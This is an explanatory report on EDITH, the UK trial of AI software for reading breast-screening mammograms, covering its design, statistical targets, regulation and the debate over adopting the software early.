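The committee had emailed 58 stakeholders during a public consultation and received eight replies. Some respondents cited a new study of past mammograms from 275,900 women. According to Freeman and colleagues' summary, AI was more sensitive but less specific than the first reader, and less accurate than double reading. The committee's reviewers judged that the study would not have changed their conclusions.

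A radiologist at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, argued that long follow-up could largely solve the verification problem, and that past mammograms are a better test of software working alone because researchers know the outcomes of so many women. The committee replied that follow-up cannot replace a biopsy at the time of screening. A later study by Kelly and colleagues partly supports both positions. They followed women for 39 months and found that the software had flagged a quarter of interval cancers, but they could not tell what would have happened if doctors had acted on those flags.

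In its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022), the UK National Screening Committee also worried that software could increase overdiagnosis. Freeman and colleagues cite autopsy studies suggesting that about 4% of women die with an undetected or harmless breast cancer, so a more sensitive reader could find many such tumours. In 2023 the committee sponsored a prospective study to fill gaps in the evidence (*UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening*, 2023). It promised to revise its position when published research changed that evidence.

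### The design of EDITH

That study became EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Sian Taylor-Phillips of Warwick, the senior author of the Freeman review, leads it with Fiona Gilbert of Cambridge. According to NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, Taylor-Phillips also wrote the committee's position statement. The trial therefore follows the committee's objections closely.

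The government announced the trial in February 2025 with £11 million of funding, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that the first centre, in Cambridgeshire, did not start until November 2026. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with a third of them in each of three arms.

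| Arm | Who reads the mammogram | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two readers | Disagreements, as now |
| Software as second reader | One reader, then the software | Disagreements between reader and software |
| Software for triage | The software first, then one reader if the score is low and two if it is high | Disagreements, and every very high score |

EDITH's separate arms allow it to compare where in the pathway software helps most, which Freeman and colleagues left open. The second-reader arm resembles the setup Google's researchers simulated. The triage arm resembles MASAI, and its readers see the software's result before they decide. In Córdoba, software could clear a woman without a human reader. Neither arm allows this, so EDITH will not show whether it is safe.

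According to the registry entry, at least two people make the final decisions about cancer in every arm. That can only apply to cases that more than one person sees, because in both software arms one reader will be enough to clear a mammogram that the software also classifies as normal.

The researchers randomise clinic days, not individual women. Everybody screened at a clinic on the same day has her mammogram read in the same way, and radiologists cannot pick the cases they read with software, as some did in Germany's PRAIM study. The cost is some precision, because women who attend on the same day tend to live near one another and pass through the same machine. With m women per clinic day and a correlation ρ between their results, the trial is worth

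n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

women who had been randomised one by one, where n is the number who took part. If 60 women attend each day and ρ is 0.001, then 660,000 women are worth about 623,000. The loss is small because cancer is rare and most of its variation is between individuals.

All women who attend a participating centre join the trial unless they opt out, so the participants should resemble the usual screening population. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells them that the software has proved as accurate as a human expert. That is a generous summary, since results vary considerably between products and machines. If a woman opts out, two people read her mammograms without the software. The researchers will interview some of the women who opt out about their reasons.

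The trial counts each woman in the arm assigned to her clinic day, even if the software cannot read her images. Women with implants, or with more than the standard four views, will have two human readers whatever their arm. The Royal Marsden radiologist had complained that studies ignored such women, and ScreenTrustCAD later excluded those with implants. Counting them gives a more realistic and less favourable result. If the software cannot read 9% of the mammograms, it must find 1.1 extra cancers per 1,000 among the rest to add one per 1,000 overall.

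### The two targets

The first target is to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than in the control arm. The researchers chose it to match the gain in MASAI's 2023 analysis. Screening in England already finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, so the same gain would be an 11% increase, compared with 20% in MASAI. With 220,000 women in each arm, the control arm should find about 1,980 cancers, and the software arm would need to find at least 2,200 to meet the target. Ignoring clustering, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.6 per 1,000, so the trial would very probably distinguish a true gain of one per 1,000 from no gain.

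The registry entry describes a harder test, however. It defines the null hypothesis, the claim that the trial tries to reject, as a gain of less than one cancer per 1,000. Read literally, this means the whole confidence interval must lie above one, which requires an observed gain of about 1.6. Software that truly added one cancer per 1,000 would then almost always fail. The researchers may only have meant that a smaller gain would not matter to patients. They should settle this in the statistical analysis plan before anyone sees the results.

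The second target is no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women, a margin the researchers set after consulting public representatives. It addresses Freeman and colleagues' demand that trials not let software reduce specificity, although the registry entry contains no rule for stopping the trial early if recalls rise. The studies of Google's system used a much wider margin of five percentage points.

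Meeting both targets at once may be difficult. Every cancer found at screening requires a recall, so detecting one more cancer per 1,000 women uses half the allowed increase in recalls, even with no extra false alarms. If the control arm recalls 40 women per 1,000, the confidence interval for an increase of one recall per 1,000 would reach about 2.2, just over the limit. MASAI's increase of 1.5 recalls per 1,000 would probably have failed this test, and Córdoba's increase of about seven would certainly have failed. To meet both targets, software will probably have to reduce false alarms as well as find more cancers, most likely through arbitration.

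### What will not be known before 2029

The main analysis covers recalls and cancers found at screening. The researchers planned to finish enrolment in November 2028 and the study in July 2029. The delayed start leaves little time to meet those dates, and CNA reports that recruitment will take three years, so it would end in late 2029.

The interval cancer result will come later, because the researchers will count these cancers after every woman has had her next screen or more than three years of follow-up. It cannot arrive before the end of 2031, and probably not before 2032. At 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each arm should have about 660. If software makes no difference, that is enough to rule out an increase of more than about 11%, a tighter limit than the 20% allowed in MASAI.

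EDITH may be too small to show a benefit. Its 660,000 women would be enough to confirm a 12% fall like the one in MASAI if they were split into two groups. But EDITH has three arms, so each comparison with the control arm covers only 440,000 women and has about a 60% chance of detecting such a fall. The registry entry lists no analysis of deaths.

The researchers will also record the size, type and grade of the cancers, and how many cancers are found in each arm at the next screen. As in MASAI, the next screen is the best check on overdiagnosis, but only if radiologists again read the control women's mammograms without software. The first participants will return in late 2029, and the health service may have adopted software for everybody by then.

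### Comparing products, machines and groups of women

The BBC reported that EDITH would test five products. The researchers assign one approved product at random to each centre, so about six centres will use each. That is too few to compare the products fairly, because centres also differ in their readers, machines and patients. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will run all the vendors' systems on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of mammography machine. The Swiss results, in which one product worked badly on Philips images, show why a single national ranking would not be enough.

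This comparison partly reintroduces the verification problem. A tumour that only the centre's own product flagged may have led to a biopsy, while a tumour that only another product would have flagged did not. Each product will therefore look better at the centres that used it. Random assignment should spread that advantage evenly, and some of the tumours that all the products missed will appear as interval cancers.

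The trial will also use the stored mammograms to measure accuracy by age, ethnicity, breast density and deprivation. An ethnic group that makes up 3% of the participants would have about 180 cancers found at screening across the whole trial, which is within the 150 to 200 that Kelly and colleagues consider necessary for a firm answer. Each arm would have only about 60, so for a group this small the trial can estimate a product's accuracy but not the effect of a reading method.

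The participating centres could also be more varied. The registry entry lists 21, all in England. The information sheet of May 2026 includes Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* mentions plans for a Scottish part of the trial.

### What certification covers

A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell mammography software in the European Union. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into a risk class that manufacturers cannot certify themselves, so an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system, technical files and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer has to state the product's intended purpose, show that it performs as claimed, and keep collecting data after the sale. The regulation does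 not require a randomised trial, and tests on past mammograms can supply much of the evidence, as they do for FDA clearance.

A CE mark leaves the most important practical decisions to the screening programme, including the operating threshold, how many people read each mammogram, the acceptable recall rate and what to do after a machine upgrade. The programme also has to keep to the software's intended purpose, which for Transpara does not include reading without a radiologist.

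The EU's AI Act classes software that needs a notified body as high-risk and adds duties for it. Manufacturers must manage risks throughout the product's life, use training and test data that adequately represent the people concerned, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The article on oversight mentions automation bias. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and monitor how the software performs. The Act does not explicitly require a person to look at every image, so the Basque researchers' view that it rules out software as the only reader is plausible but unsettled.

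For medical devices, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces Great Britain's own device rules and still accepts CE-marked devices as well as those with the British UKCA mark. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. None of these systems assesses whether using a device in a national programme would do more good than harm, which the committee has to judge.

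The European Commission's 2019 guidelines address the reading method, not the product. They favour double reading with consensus or arbitration over single reading, but they do not bind national programmes. A country can therefore replace its second reader with software without breaking any rule, provided the product's certificate allows it.

### Local tests and monitoring after rollout

Recent proposals go beyond what certification requires. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a programme should validate software locally and monitor it prospectively, because their prediction interval for a new setting is wide. They also call for a randomised trial in a second health system, which EDITH provides. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, criticises evaluations that measure the software's performance but not what happens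 to patients, and cites Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' suggestion to use interval cancers. *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, Milch and Lee's 2025 commentary on an external test of a commercial product, lists better detection and fewer recalls among the aims of using such software. An external test on past mammograms can measure accuracy, but recalls depend on radiologists' decisions, so measuring a change in recalls requires a study in live screening.

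The screening unit in Derby ran a local test in which the software recalled more women than the human readers and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. A certificate would not have revealed this. The Derby hospitals have signed up for EDITH, in which every centre begins with a set-up phase. During this phase, two readers assess each mammogram as usual while the software also reads it, so that staff can check that it works as expected and get used to its results. The readers may consider those results when they decide whom to recall. This should expose a badly set threshold like the one in Google's live run, provided the phase lasts long enough and somebody compares the recall rates.

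Products also change after a programme has bought them. Stakeholders in the 2021 consultation proposed a national set of mammograms on which regulators could test each new version. The committee liked the idea but warned that a company could try many versions on the same set and pick the one that scored best by chance. Suppose the set contains 500 cancers and a company submits 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 85%. The standard error of each version's measured sensitivity would be about 1.6 percentage points, and if the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 88% on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would grow with every version tested. Keeping the images secret does not prevent this if companies learn their scores.

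One of EDITH's registered objectives is to develop a surveillance method for a national rollout. The trial will collect much of the necessary data, including how often the software fails to read a mammogram, how many cases go to arbitration, and how readers behave with different products and thresholds. The registry entry does not specify who would monitor these figures after the trial or what change would lead a centre to switch the software off. Without such rules, a programme could record signs that a product is failing and not act on them.

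### The case for and against adopting earlier

The main argument for adopting the technology before the trial's results are in is the shortage of staff. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) claims that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently" and could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. The trial is meant to test the first claim. Hologic, which makes mammography machines and sells software for them, told the committee in 2021 that the health service could not carry on as usual and should start with triage.

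The committee rejected a gradual introduction because each use of the software has its own risks and needs its own evidence. This reasoning was convincing in 2021, when nobody had tested triage in live screening. It is weaker now that MASAI has shown that triage is non-inferior on interval cancers, with 44% fewer readings. If triage finds one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, each year of delay leaves about 2,100 women in Britain with cancers that the programme could have found at that screen, though some of those cancers would never have harmed them.

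But MASAI tested one product at one reading unit, on women screened every 18 months to two years, with a baseline detection rate well below England's. If recalls in Britain rose as much as they did in Córdoba, services would call back nearly 15,000 more women a year. The clearest warning comes from the United States, where clinics adopted CAD within a few years on the strength of laboratory studies and researchers later found no benefit. Early adoption would also remove the control group that EDITH needs. The trial already gives software-assisted reading to about 440,000 women, so Britain is making some use of the technology while it waits.

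Faster reading alone would not solve the staffing problem either. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Roadevin and Hill (2025), in *AI interventions in cancer screening*, object to making AI a priority. Software helps only women who attend screening, and attendance fell from 74.9% in 2018 to 66.4% in 2023. They argue that new software should save money, which the health service could then spend on reaching women who do not attend. They cite a review in which all ten methods of raising attendance worked.

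A rough calculation supports Roadevin and Hill. Returning to the 2018 attendance rate would mean screening 85 more women for every 1,000 invited, and finding about 0.77 more cancers at England's detection rate. Software that met EDITH's target would find 0.66 more among the 664 who attend. The women who stay away may also have more advanced cancers, which would make reaching them more valuable. EDITH will measure the cost of each reading method, so its results will show whether software saves the money that Roadevin and Hill want to spend elsewhere.
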